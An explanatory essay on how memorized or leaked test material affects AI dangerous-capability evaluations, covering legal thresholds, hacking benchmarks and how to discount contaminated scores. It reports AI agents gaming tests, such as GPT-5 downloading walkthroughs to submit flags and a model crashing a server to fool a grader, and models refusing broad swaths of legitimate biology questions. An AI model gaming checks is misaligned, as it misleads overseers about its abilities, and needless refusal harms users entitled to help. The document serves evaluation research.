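One commenter on the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a different concern, that the ban would encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk, particularly in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that the law also requires companies to publish risk assessments, and one guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement was not made in good faith. If that guess is right, the ban will mostly be enforceable against developers whose own records contradict what they published.

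### Baselines in company policies

Under SB 53, developers set their own danger thresholds. Large developers must publish those thresholds and follow their published frameworks, but the law does not specify what they should compare a model with.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done otherwise. The assistance must enable a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. OpenAI applied the High level to the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026.

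OpenAI's threshold depends on what a person can accomplish, unlike California's exclusion, which depends on where information is available. A model that recites a public procedure may give novices meaningful counterfactual assistance if they can't find or assemble the procedure with a search engine. If they could do just as well with a search engine from 2021, the model doesn't cross the threshold, however much it has memorized. The trials comparing novices with and without models are therefore direct evidence about OpenAI's threshold but have much less bearing on whether California's exclusion applies.

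Fixing the year also keeps developers from missing a large increase that builds up in small steps, which can happen when they compare each model only with the previous one. California instead prevents this by not counting foundation models as public sources.

OpenAI's date is also ambiguous, because the threshold refers to tools from 2021 without specifying which year's information they would search. Suppose a bakery first published its recipe in 2024 and a model memorized it. A 2021 search engine would find the recipe on today's web but not on the web of 2021. If the baseline includes only information from 2021, reciting the recipe could count as new help, even though the recipe is now public and California's law would probably exclude it.

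OpenAI also uses the 2021 date when choosing which dangers to track. One of its criteria, partly based on a framework from Meta, is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with tools available in 2021 and without frontier AI. A danger can therefore count as net new even if experts could already cause the same harm using published papers, as long as novices could not.

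OpenAI's definition of the higher "Critical" level doesn't include a year. A model reaches this level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. A model that only recites is unlikely to meet either condition. It might help an expert look things up, but the expert would have to supply whatever was new.

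OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, uses two baselines across its three tiers of weapons risk. A model is in Tier 1 if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines" or gives experts minor help. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold from the *Preparedness Framework*, including its 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 closely follows the Critical threshold.

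The Tier 1 description gives no year for its search engine comparison. Search engines now often show AI-written summaries, so a model might offer little advantage over a current search engine but a large advantage over one from 2021. It would then fit the descriptions of both tiers. Comparing models with 2021 search engines is safer, because otherwise each improvement in AI search would make the next model look less dangerous.

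Judging by OpenAI's examples, memorized text seems to belong in Tier 1. The Tier 1 examples include gathering public information within a single field and giving "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters", so a model could recite a complete recipe with quantities and temperatures and stay in that tier. The Tier 2 example is information resembling a conversation with an expert. A non-specialist would struggle to get this information from the open internet or manuals, and it makes successful troubleshooting possible. A recipe assembled from twenty sources in several fields could be that hard to get, but a model that only recites would often not make successful troubleshooting possible.

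The examples are less strict than the threshold they illustrate. A novice who needs only a complete procedure could get meaningful help from a model that can't troubleshoot. An assessor who relied on the examples might put that model in Tier 1, while one who ran a trial comparing it with 2021 tools might put it in Tier 2.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, with no baseline year specified. In its trials, Anthropic has instead compared people who use Claude with people who have only the internet. On that comparison, recited public information counts if it makes a real difference to the user. Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, also provides for published risk reports and external review, so outside reviewers may be able to question the choice of comparison group.

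In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. Reciting public information is much less likely to bring a model to this threshold, because a state program can employ people to read the literature and so gains little from a model that has memorized it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the bill with SB 53 before the governor acted on it, so the comparison does not cover changes negotiated at signing. Unlike SB 53, the bill prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer would be responsible only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of its activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it.

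Under those tests, public availability would be evidence about causation. If an attacker could have found the same page in five minutes, the developer could argue that its model was not a substantial factor in the harm. That argument would be weaker if the attacker had searched for months without success before the model recited the missing steps. A court could weigh the model's advantage over a search engine in each case without first deciding whether two texts were substantially similar in form.

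OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its description of weapons risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that recites public information can lower a barrier if people struggle to find or understand that information, so this description doesn't exempt information merely because it is public. Other companies may apply the code differently.

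Using one document for both jurisdictions could affect OpenAI's obligations in California. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its published framework, which contains the 2021 baseline, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI must apply that baseline to public information too. OpenAI could reply that the law defines such a framework as procedures for catastrophic risks, and that the legal definition of those risks excludes risks from public information.

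### What the rules imply for a model that only recites

Suppose a model cannot reason about hazardous subjects and can only repeat a procedure it has memorized. The table shows how each rule would probably treat the model, depending on where the procedure came from.

| Rule | One public page | Twenty scattered public sources | A private document |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Excluded | Unsettled, but probably not excluded | Not excluded |
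| OpenAI's High threshold | Crossed only if novices could not have managed with 2021 tools | More likely to be crossed, because searching is harder | Crossed if the document enables novices to create a known threat |
| Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training | Crossed only if recitation helps significantly | More likely to be crossed | Crossed if the help is significant |
| New York's RAISE bill, as passed in 2025 | Developer has a good argument that the model was not a substantial factor | Argument is weaker | Argument is weakest |

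None of these rules exempts a model just because it memorized its answers. To use California's exclusion, a developer has to match the model's answers to public sources, and searching its own training data would be a good first step. To show that the model stays below OpenAI's High threshold, the developer needs evidence of how well people perform when using the model, such as a trial in which novices who use it do no better than novices with 2021 tools.

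A low clean score would not be enough for either purpose.

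## What does memorization mean in tests of hacking ability?

A memorized attack on a piece of software, unlike a memorized bread recipe, stops working once the owner installs a fix. The memorized answer to a hacking puzzle is useless outside that puzzle. An assessor who learns that a model recalled something during a hacking test therefore needs to know what it recalled and whether that still works on anyone's computer.

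Most hacking tests take one of two forms. In one, a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a deliberately insecure program and find a secret string of characters called the flag. In the other, it has to attack real software through an already published flaw. In both, the model acts as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

### Puzzles with a hidden flag

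*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest. In one puzzle, the model has to get into a website protected by one-time passwords. The supplied files reveal a username and password, and a programming mistake lets the model bypass the one-time password. The files contain only a dummy flag, so the model has to break into the site itself to get the real one.

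Competitors often post walkthroughs after a contest, and a walkthrough may contain both the flag and the method for finding it. A model that memorized only the flag would earn full marks, but the flag is useless outside the contest. The method might transfer. Many websites have careless login checks, for example, and a model that learned to get past one may get past others. Training on a walkthrough can therefore both inflate a model's score and make it better at hacking.

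In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a program does without seeing its source code. They first gave models only the description of each puzzle, not the program, so a model could hardly produce the flag except from memory. On puzzles from picoCTF, an easier contest, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag 7.4% of the time, which is probably only two flags, since the reported percentages imply about 27 picoCTF puzzles. On the harder NYU-CTF set, no model produced a complete flag.

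The team then gave the models the programs but renamed the puzzles or reworded their descriptions, and retested each model on the puzzles it had already solved. Success fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by 7.7 to 30 points on NYU-CTF. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on surface cues, but that most of their successes involve real analysis.

Some of that fall is probably chance. Each model had one attempt at each version, and a model that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt at the same task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, reran a different set of hacking tasks unchanged, and the model failed on 11 of the 56 (20%) it had solved the first time. The fall was larger on NYU-CTF, even though the models showed almost no recall of flags there. Chance would also explain this, since NYU-CTF's puzzles are harder and results on harder puzzles tend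 to be less stable.

A walkthrough on the web doesn't guarantee that a model has learned from it. *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, includes 150 capture-the-flag puzzles, 85 of which have official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85. The paper concludes that contamination has not meaningfully inflated scores, but organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard puzzles.

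### Exploits work until someone installs the patch

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalog of known software flaws. The model succeeds if it carries out one of eight kinds of attack, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. In one version it receives the published description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find a way in without the description. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best agents of early 2025 succeeded 12.5% of the time with the description and 10% without it.

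If a model has memorized a working exploit for one of these flaws, the exploit should also work outside the test, on any computer that still runs the vulnerable version in a similar setup. The model therefore has a real capability, even if it understands nothing about the exploit.

Many such computers exist. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 for its annual report on data breaches. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Linux fixes are delayed further because they have to pass from the main version to the versions people run. Pu and colleagues write that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

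But attackers use few published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months. A third of the 495 were in systems for managing website content. A model that has memorized ten exploits for popular website software may therefore be more dangerous than one that has memorized a thousand for programs hardly anyone runs, a difference that counting memorized exploits would not show.

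The memorized exploit may also be broken. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) found public exploits for more than 10,000 flaws from 2025, but many of those written by AI did not work or were fakes. Genuine exploits often need repair too. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) tested proofs of concept, which are short demonstrations that a flaw is real, for 150 flaws. Participants eventually got 78.7% to work, but 50.7% needed additional work first. A model that can only recite would often give its user the broken version, and the user would need the skill to repair it.

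Memorization doesn't help a model exploit the newest flaws. Garrity puts the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack at 80 days. A model released several months after its training data ends can't have memorized an exploit for a newly published flaw, so it has to work from the description or the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch helps locate the flaw because it shows which part of the program was wrong. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours, which used to take days or weeks.

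Memorized exploits therefore matter most for weaker models. If a model can rebuild an exploit from the patch, it gives an attacker about the same help whether or not it saw the exploit in training. A weaker model that can't do this is dangerous only where it has memorized an exploit, and then mainly to organizations that haven't patched old flaws.

### Finding a flaw that nobody has published

None of this shows that a model can find a new flaw. Epoch AI treats finding a weakness and developing an exploit for it as separate abilities, and an attacker without a published flaw to use needs both. Remembering an exploit removes the need to develop one, but only for the flaw it targets. Remembering a method may help a model find new flaws, but a tester would have to check that on software whose flaws are not already public.

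*MobileCybench* (2026) reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol built a working exploit for a flaw in ownCloud, a file-sharing program. The flaw had been public for more than two years before the model's training data ended, so the paper counts the result as building an exploit, although it could easily have been mistaken for finding a new flaw. That classification is right, but the exploit is still a danger to anyone running the old version of ownCloud.

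When Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's older hacking tests, the company switched to tests that use flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Anthropic explained that tests based on known flaws make it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of discovery that memory can't easily explain. The test contains 1,507 published flaws from 188 software projects. In its main version, the model receives a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. GPT-4.1 also received code without a description, and found 5 of 142 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Agents running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then searched the latest versions of 431 projects, and the team confirmed 25 previously unknown flaws.

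Nine more turned up by accident, when models trying to reproduce a known flaw triggered a different one. Such accidents can also inflate scores. Ding and Wu (2026) report in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* that the model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when they required evidence that it had triggered the intended flaw. The second figure is less certain because a language model helped make those judgments. The difference matters for a claim about reproducing particular flaws, but an attacker may not care which flaw caused the crash.

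### What CAISI found in its test logs

Models can also look up an answer during a test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test logs for such cases and published the results in December 2025. On the 40 Cybench puzzles, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found.

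Some agents found the flag (the solution string) for one Cybench puzzle without going online, because CAISI had accidentally left it in a configuration file they could read. Agents also tried to guess flags from words in the puzzle descriptions, but never succeeded.

Hamin and Edelman estimate in CAISI's overview of the findings that at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs contain a success due to cheating. The true rate may be higher because the search tool could miss cases. That share is small, but when a model attempts each of 40 puzzles once, each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a few answers found online could change which of two similar models scores higher.

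In at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a model succeeded without using the intended flaw. One model sent so much data that the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a successful attack. The models had not remembered or looked up an exploit in these cases, and CAISI counts them as grader gaming, separately from solution contamination.

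*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes fixes for several such loopholes in CVE-Bench and a change aimed at memorization. The test used to contain fixed secrets, which a new model might have seen in training, and it now generates new ones each time it runs. A model can no longer pass by remembering the secret, but one that remembers a working exploit can still use it to get the new secret. This is a good design for a misuse test, because it still counts knowledge that an attacker could use while no longer rewarding a model for remembering a secret that exists only in the test.

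### What would a real attacker have?

CAISI defines solution contamination as a model's access to information beyond what the tester intended and what would be available in the real situation the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet, so a model that downloads a later version of the code containing the fix has an unrealistic advantage.

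By the same comparison, using an online walkthrough is improper on Cybench, because the puzzles stand in for real systems and nobody publishes a walkthrough for breaking into a particular company's server. Taking the flag from the configuration file was improper too, because it was there only by the tester's mistake. But finding a password in a file can be a legitimate way to solve a puzzle, as in the one-time password example, because real companies also leave passwords in files.

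Suppose instead that an attacker with web access wants to break into a company whose software has a published flaw. The attacker can read the description of the flaw, any analyses of it and any public exploit. Finding the exploit online is realistic in this case, so a model that succeeds that way should count as evidence of what this attacker could do.

Yet CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench forbid models from looking up exploit code or detailed analyses. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* does let them download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The rule is sensible if the test is meant to show whether a model can develop an exploit by itself, but the score probably understates what an attacker could do with the model and a web browser. CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the upper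 limit of a model's ability.

Agents can do much better when they are given a public proof of concept. The 2026 study *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* tested attacks on published flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. It reports that agents succeeded in 37 of 495 cases (7.5%) without a public proof of concept and in 113 of 495 (22.8%) with one. This suggests that the models had not memorized most of these proofs of concept in a usable form, because a model that already knew one should have gained little from receiving a copy.

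An attacker searching for an unknown flaw has no description or exploit to look up. Test writers often imitate this situation by taking an old flaw and hiding its description, as CVE-Bench does in one of its versions. If the model looks up the description, it gets help that such an attacker couldn't have, so its success isn't evidence that it can find new flaws.

CAISI treats information that was in the training data as a separate problem. But its realistic-setting criterion can be extended to memorized information, because someone using the model to attack a real system has access to whatever the model has memorized. The table shows the results.

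| What the model remembers | Test of attacking a published flaw | Test of finding an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle's flag | Does not count, because no real system uses that string | Does not count, for the same reason |
| A general method | Counts | Counts |
| An exploit for the flaw in the test | Counts, if people still run unpatched systems | Does not count, because nobody could have written about a flaw that is truly unknown |

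Like other public information, a memorized exploit adds less danger if the attacker could easily have found a working one without the model.

### Success before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If models succeed mainly by remembering published exploits, they should do much better on flaws published before the cutoff than on later ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for CyberGym, and Pu and colleagues (2026) made it for 100 Linux flaws that people had shown to be exploitable. In the Linux test, the model received the patch and had to crash the unpatched system without using the internet.

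| Test | Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |
| Linux flaws | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 52.4% (22 of 42) |
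| Linux flaws | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% (28 of 58) | 45.2% (19 of 42) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, and three of the models did slightly better on the newer flaws. Memory of particular exploits is therefore unlikely to explain most of these successes. That is good news for benchmark designers but should worry security assessors, because the models can also attack flaws published after their training ended.

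The comparisons are too small to show that memory made no difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's success rate was 6 points higher on older flaws, but the 95% interval runs from 13 points higher on newer flaws to 26 points higher on older ones. GPT-4.1's success rate was about two-fifths lower on newer flaws, but it had only eight successes on them, too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

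Another comparison uses smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to *Anthropic Can Now Crack Smart Contracts*, models succeeded on 207 of the 405 (51%), and on 19 of the 34 (56%) that attackers exploited after the training cutoff. These figures combine the successes of several models, so they can't show whether any one model did worse on those 34.

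Older and newer flaws may also differ in difficulty. *JavaVulBench* tests whether models can recognize flawed Java code, and the 2026 paper reports that the four strongest commercial models scored higher when it left out flaws published before their cutoffs. If the models were relying on memory, their scores should have dropped. The paper suggests that the older flaws were harder, which could hide an advantage from memory. Pu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking that their two groups contained similar types of flaw. The kernel study did not compare older and newer flaws, because only three of its flaws were recent enough.

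A flaw's publication date is an imperfect guide to what a model could have seen. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) warns that research or exploits may circulate before a flaw enters the public catalog. Of the flaws Garrity counted, 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. *Benchmarking Practices* adds that testing only new flaws leaves out older techniques that still matter, since company networks often contain old systems. This is a serious omission in a misuse test because memorized exploits are most useful against those systems.

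The CyberGym models in the table were also much weaker than current ones. Wang and colleagues found a best success rate of 22% in 2025, whereas *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. Repeating the comparison on the same flaws may no longer be possible, because CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April 2025 and the training data of a model such as GPT-5.6-Sol runs past November of that year, so every flaw in the test predates the model's cutoff.

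## When should a contaminated result be discounted, and by how much?

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Because exposure to old flaws might have affected that result, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%.

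Memory probably doesn't explain the whole 61-point difference. The newer version covers 20 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI warns that some of them may not permit the attack that the test requires, so a perfect score may be impossible. But 39% isn't the right figure for every purpose either, because remembered exploits still work on browsers that nobody has updated. How much an assessor should discount the 100% score on the older version depends on the conclusion it is meant to support.

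### A procedure in five steps

1. State the exact claim. "The model is dangerous" is too vague to test, but "the model can give a beginner the whole recipe for the secret loaf" is not.
2. Identify what the model memorized, which could be a letter from an answer key, a few facts, a full procedure or a general method.
3. Ask whether a malicious user would have the same access, which rules out answers left on the tester's computer.
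4. Check whether the recall is usable, for example by rewording the question and removing the answer options.
5. Choose the score that fits the claim, and publish the others beside it.

On the baking exam, the model scored 74% overall and 60% on the questions that had not leaked. It answered 38 leaked questions correctly. Suppose the assessor rewords those 38 and removes the answer options, and the model still gets 28 right. For the other ten, it had memorized only the letter of the correct option. If the model also still gets all 36 of its correct unleaked questions right after the same changes, a rival baker could get 64 of the 100 details from it.

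The assessor now has three scores. The 60% still applies to new questions about baking, and the 64% is the share of the tested details that a rival could extract. The 74% is mainly useful for comparison with other published results.

Outsiders often can't complete the second step because they don't know what the model trained on. They can still do the calculation twice, once assuming the model memorized the suspect answers and once assuming it didn't. If both results lead to the same decision, they can act without knowing whether the model memorized the answers.

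The 39% is the right score for judging whether Astra can write exploits for newly published flaws. The 100% better reflects its ability to attack outdated browsers, provided that the exploits work outside the test. Neither score directly shows whether Astra can find unpublished flaws, which is part of what OpenAI means by "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. But Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the newer test, and in expert-led assessments it used unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers. With this evidence, OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion without the 100%.

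### How the discount depends on the claim

The table uses bread as the stand-in and applies the procedure to four claims that people commonly base on a test of hazardous knowledge. Discounting an answer fully means treating it as no evidence for the claim and scoring the model on the remaining questions. An answer with no discount counts like any other correct answer.

| Claim | Model memorized an answer key | Model memorized isolated facts | Model memorized a full procedure | Model memorized a general method |
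|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can recite this procedure | Fully: the letter "C" contains no steps | Partly: the facts may be steps, but their order is missing | Not at all: the claim is about recall | Partly: the model may understand dough without having the bakery's quantities |
| Knows this field | Fully: letters contain no knowledge of baking | Partly: the facts are real knowledge, but leaked facts don't represent the rest | Partly: one recipe is a small part of baking | Not at all: people who know a field have also learned its methods |
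| Can solve new problems in it | Fully: a new problem has no key | Fully: the model hasn't stored the answer to a new problem | Fully: the recipe doesn't cover the new problem | Not at all, if the model applies the method correctly to altered questions |
| Gives a novice uplift | Fully: the novice gets nothing to use | Partly: they help a novice who lacks only those facts | Partly: it helps a novice who can follow it and couldn't easily have found it | Partly: a test score can't show whether the novice could act on the advice |

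To apply a partial discount, the assessor can count the memorized answer once, as something a user could obtain, without letting it raise the estimate of how the model would do on questions outside the test. Isolated facts need no discount if only source documents leaked into the training data and the test writers sampled the subject evenly.

Leaked questions do the most damage to the claim that a model can solve new problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* says that contamination can reduce a test of reasoning to a test of weaker abilities. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that exposed questions become worse at separating strong models from weak ones, so much of the useful information is in the hard questions that have not leaked. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can solve new problems should rely on those questions, even if there are few, and accept a wide margin of error.

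Uplift never escapes a discount in the table because it also depends on the novice and on the baseline.

### How far a leak should lower the estimate

The overall score may still be evidence of danger even when a leak has contaminated many of the answers. Suppose an assessor thinks, before testing, that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would score high 95% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

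Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 285 of those score high. The other 700 are safe, and 70 of them score high. So 285 of the 355 high scorers are dangerous, and a high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 80%.

Now suppose the questions have leaked, so safe models score high 60% of the time. That makes 420 safe high scorers instead of 70. The 285 dangerous models are now about 40% of the 705 high scorers.

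The leak has halved the estimate, but it is still above the original 30%. A high score remains evidence of danger as long as dangerous models earn one more often than safe models do. The estimate would return to 30% only if safe models also scored high 95% of the time. An assessor who ignores the result because the test was contaminated is assuming that they do.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the result occurs with a dangerous model as with a safe one. In the example, the ratio is 9.5 for the clean test (95% divided by 10%) and about 1.6 for the leaked one. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by the ratio gives the new odds that the model is dangerous.

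The percentages in the example are invented, and a real assessor would have to estimate them. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, recommends a positive control, a reference model that the tester knows has the capability. Running the test on it shows how often a dangerous model scores high. It is harder to estimate how often a safe model scores high after a leak. One way would be to take a model known to be weak, train it on the leaked questions, and see how far its score rises.

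*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with general benchmarks. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and no test questions. The average gain was 10.8 points, but the model gained 18 points on one mathematics competition and nothing on another.

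A gain in points from a leak matters only if it lifts safe models over the threshold for a high score. Suppose safe models' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 10% of them clear the threshold without a leak. With a gain of 10.8 points, 42% would clear it, and a model with a high score would then have a 49% chance of being dangerous. The leak would have to add about 15 points for 60% of safe models to clear the threshold, as in the example. By the same reasoning, an 11-point leak is a poor explanation for a score 30 points above the threshold.

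### When the discount changes the decision

Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, and safeguards that would avert it cost 10. If the probability that the model is dangerous is 80%, the safeguards avert 80 units on average, and if it is 40%, they avert 40. They are worth having whenever that probability is above 10%, so both the clean result and the contaminated one justify them. Kaur's version of the rule counts the cost only when the model turns out to be safe, which lowers the threshold slightly, to 9.1%.

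In this example, the assessor's starting estimate of 30% was already above the 10% threshold, so safeguards were justified before anyone ran the test. Only a low score could change that decision, so a high score would not affect it, whether or not the questions leaked.

In other cases the leak changes the decision. If safeguards cost half as much as the harm they avert, the line moves to 50%, and only the clean result justifies them. The starting estimate can also make the leak matter. If an assessor starts at 5%, a high score would raise the estimate to 33% on the clean test but only to 7.7% on the leaked one, which is below the original 10% line. It therefore makes sense to calculate both estimates before arguing about the leak, since the argument affects the decision only when they fall on opposite sides of the line.

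### False alarms have costs too

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that safeguards cost a tenth of the harm they prevent, and there is a good case that this fraction is often too low.

Safeguards against biological misuse already block a lot of legitimate science. When OpenAI compared Astra with its rivals, it left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because those models refuse most of the questions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 switches users to a weaker model for a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. OpenAI concedes that its own checks on Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

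Safeguards may also avert less harm than the calculation assumes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* observes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Suppose attackers stopped by the safeguards can get 80% of the same help from such a model. The safeguards then avert only 20 of the 100 units of harm but still cost 10, so justifying them takes a probability above 50%, which is more than the contaminated result supports.

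If developers keep announcing that harmless models have reached a danger threshold, other companies and governments will also have reason to stop trusting their warnings. Of 100 safe models, the clean test in the example would flag 10 and the leaked test 60. Anthropic has a related problem, because its models now pass most of the quick biology tests and it has no strong argument that the risk is either low or high. It took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a "weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

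These drawbacks are a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but a weaker reason to ignore a contaminated result. SecureBio also found that refusing too little and refusing too much do not trade off one for one, so a model can become safer without turning away more legitimate users. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted-access programs for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where a developer relaxes the model's restrictions. Anthropic says it introduced its 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost to the company.

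A developer can also protect trust by reporting its uncertainty accurately. If its estimate is 40%, it can say "We could not rule this out, and some of the questions had leaked," but it would be inaccurate to say "The model has crossed the threshold." Safeguards are easier to reverse than a disaster, so a developer can apply them first and then retest the model with questions that have not leaked.

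### Ruling in and ruling out

One complete and correct recitation that the tester can reproduce is enough to show that a model can recite a particular procedure, even if the test material leaked into the training data. Kaur points out that the strength of such a finding depends on the testing method's false positive rate. If that rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 20.

Ruling out a capability is harder, because the assessor has to infer its absence from the system's failure on tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The developer claims that a system is safe because it crosses none of the capability thresholds, and has to justify both the thresholds and the tests.

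Leaked test questions can strengthen the argument that a model lacks a capability. A student who fails an exam after seeing the answer key probably knows less than one who fails it unaided. Similarly, a model that fails a test after training on the questions failed despite having help it would not have had on a clean test.

On the clean test in the example, 5% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones score low, so a low score cuts the probability of danger from 30% to 2.3%. After the leak, only 40% of safe models score low. How far a low score then reduces the probability of danger depends on how much the leak also raised the dangerous models' scores.

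| Result | Clean test | Leak helps only safe models | Leak helps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80% | 40% | 42% |
| Low score | 2.3% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

In the last column, the leak reduces the dangerous models' failure rate from 5% to 0.5%, which makes failure much stronger evidence of inability than on the clean test. In the middle column, their failure rate stays at 5%, and failure becomes weaker evidence. Failure is equally strong evidence on both tests when the dangerous models fail the leaked test about 2.2% of the time.

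Which column applies depends on why a dangerous model would fail. Leaked answers help a model that would otherwise fail because it lacks a few of them, but not one that fails because it refuses, runs out of time or can't operate the testing software. Failure on a leaked test is therefore strong evidence only when the testers have tried properly to draw out the model's ability, with good tools, enough attempts and some way of dealing with refusals.

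Readers usually can't check whether testers made that effort. Angulo and colleagues argue that a claim of inability without a stated effort budget describes the limits of the test setup rather than those of the model. Only 13% of the documents they audited gave the budget in full. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in those models. For a leaked test, the ideal control would be a capable model trained on the same leak.

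Refusals alone can determine whether a model scores above or below a warning threshold. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles in biological work and used the experts' consensus score, 80%, as the threshold. Astra scored 63%, below the threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound.

For an assessor to treat a model's remaining errors as failures despite help, the model must also have learned something from the leak. In the experiment with three copies of each test, the model scored 77.5% on one competition whether or not it had trained on the questions, so exposure had not helped it there.

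Astra scored below OpenAI's warning line on a biology test whose material it had probably seen. The test was OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which is built on published protocols. Astra scored 45%, with refusals counted as successes, and the line was 54%. It scored 63% on TroubleshootingBench, far above the line of 36%, even though that test uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own lab work and that are not online. Each line marks the performance of a scientist at about the 80th percentile, though OpenAI set the two lines with different groups of experts.

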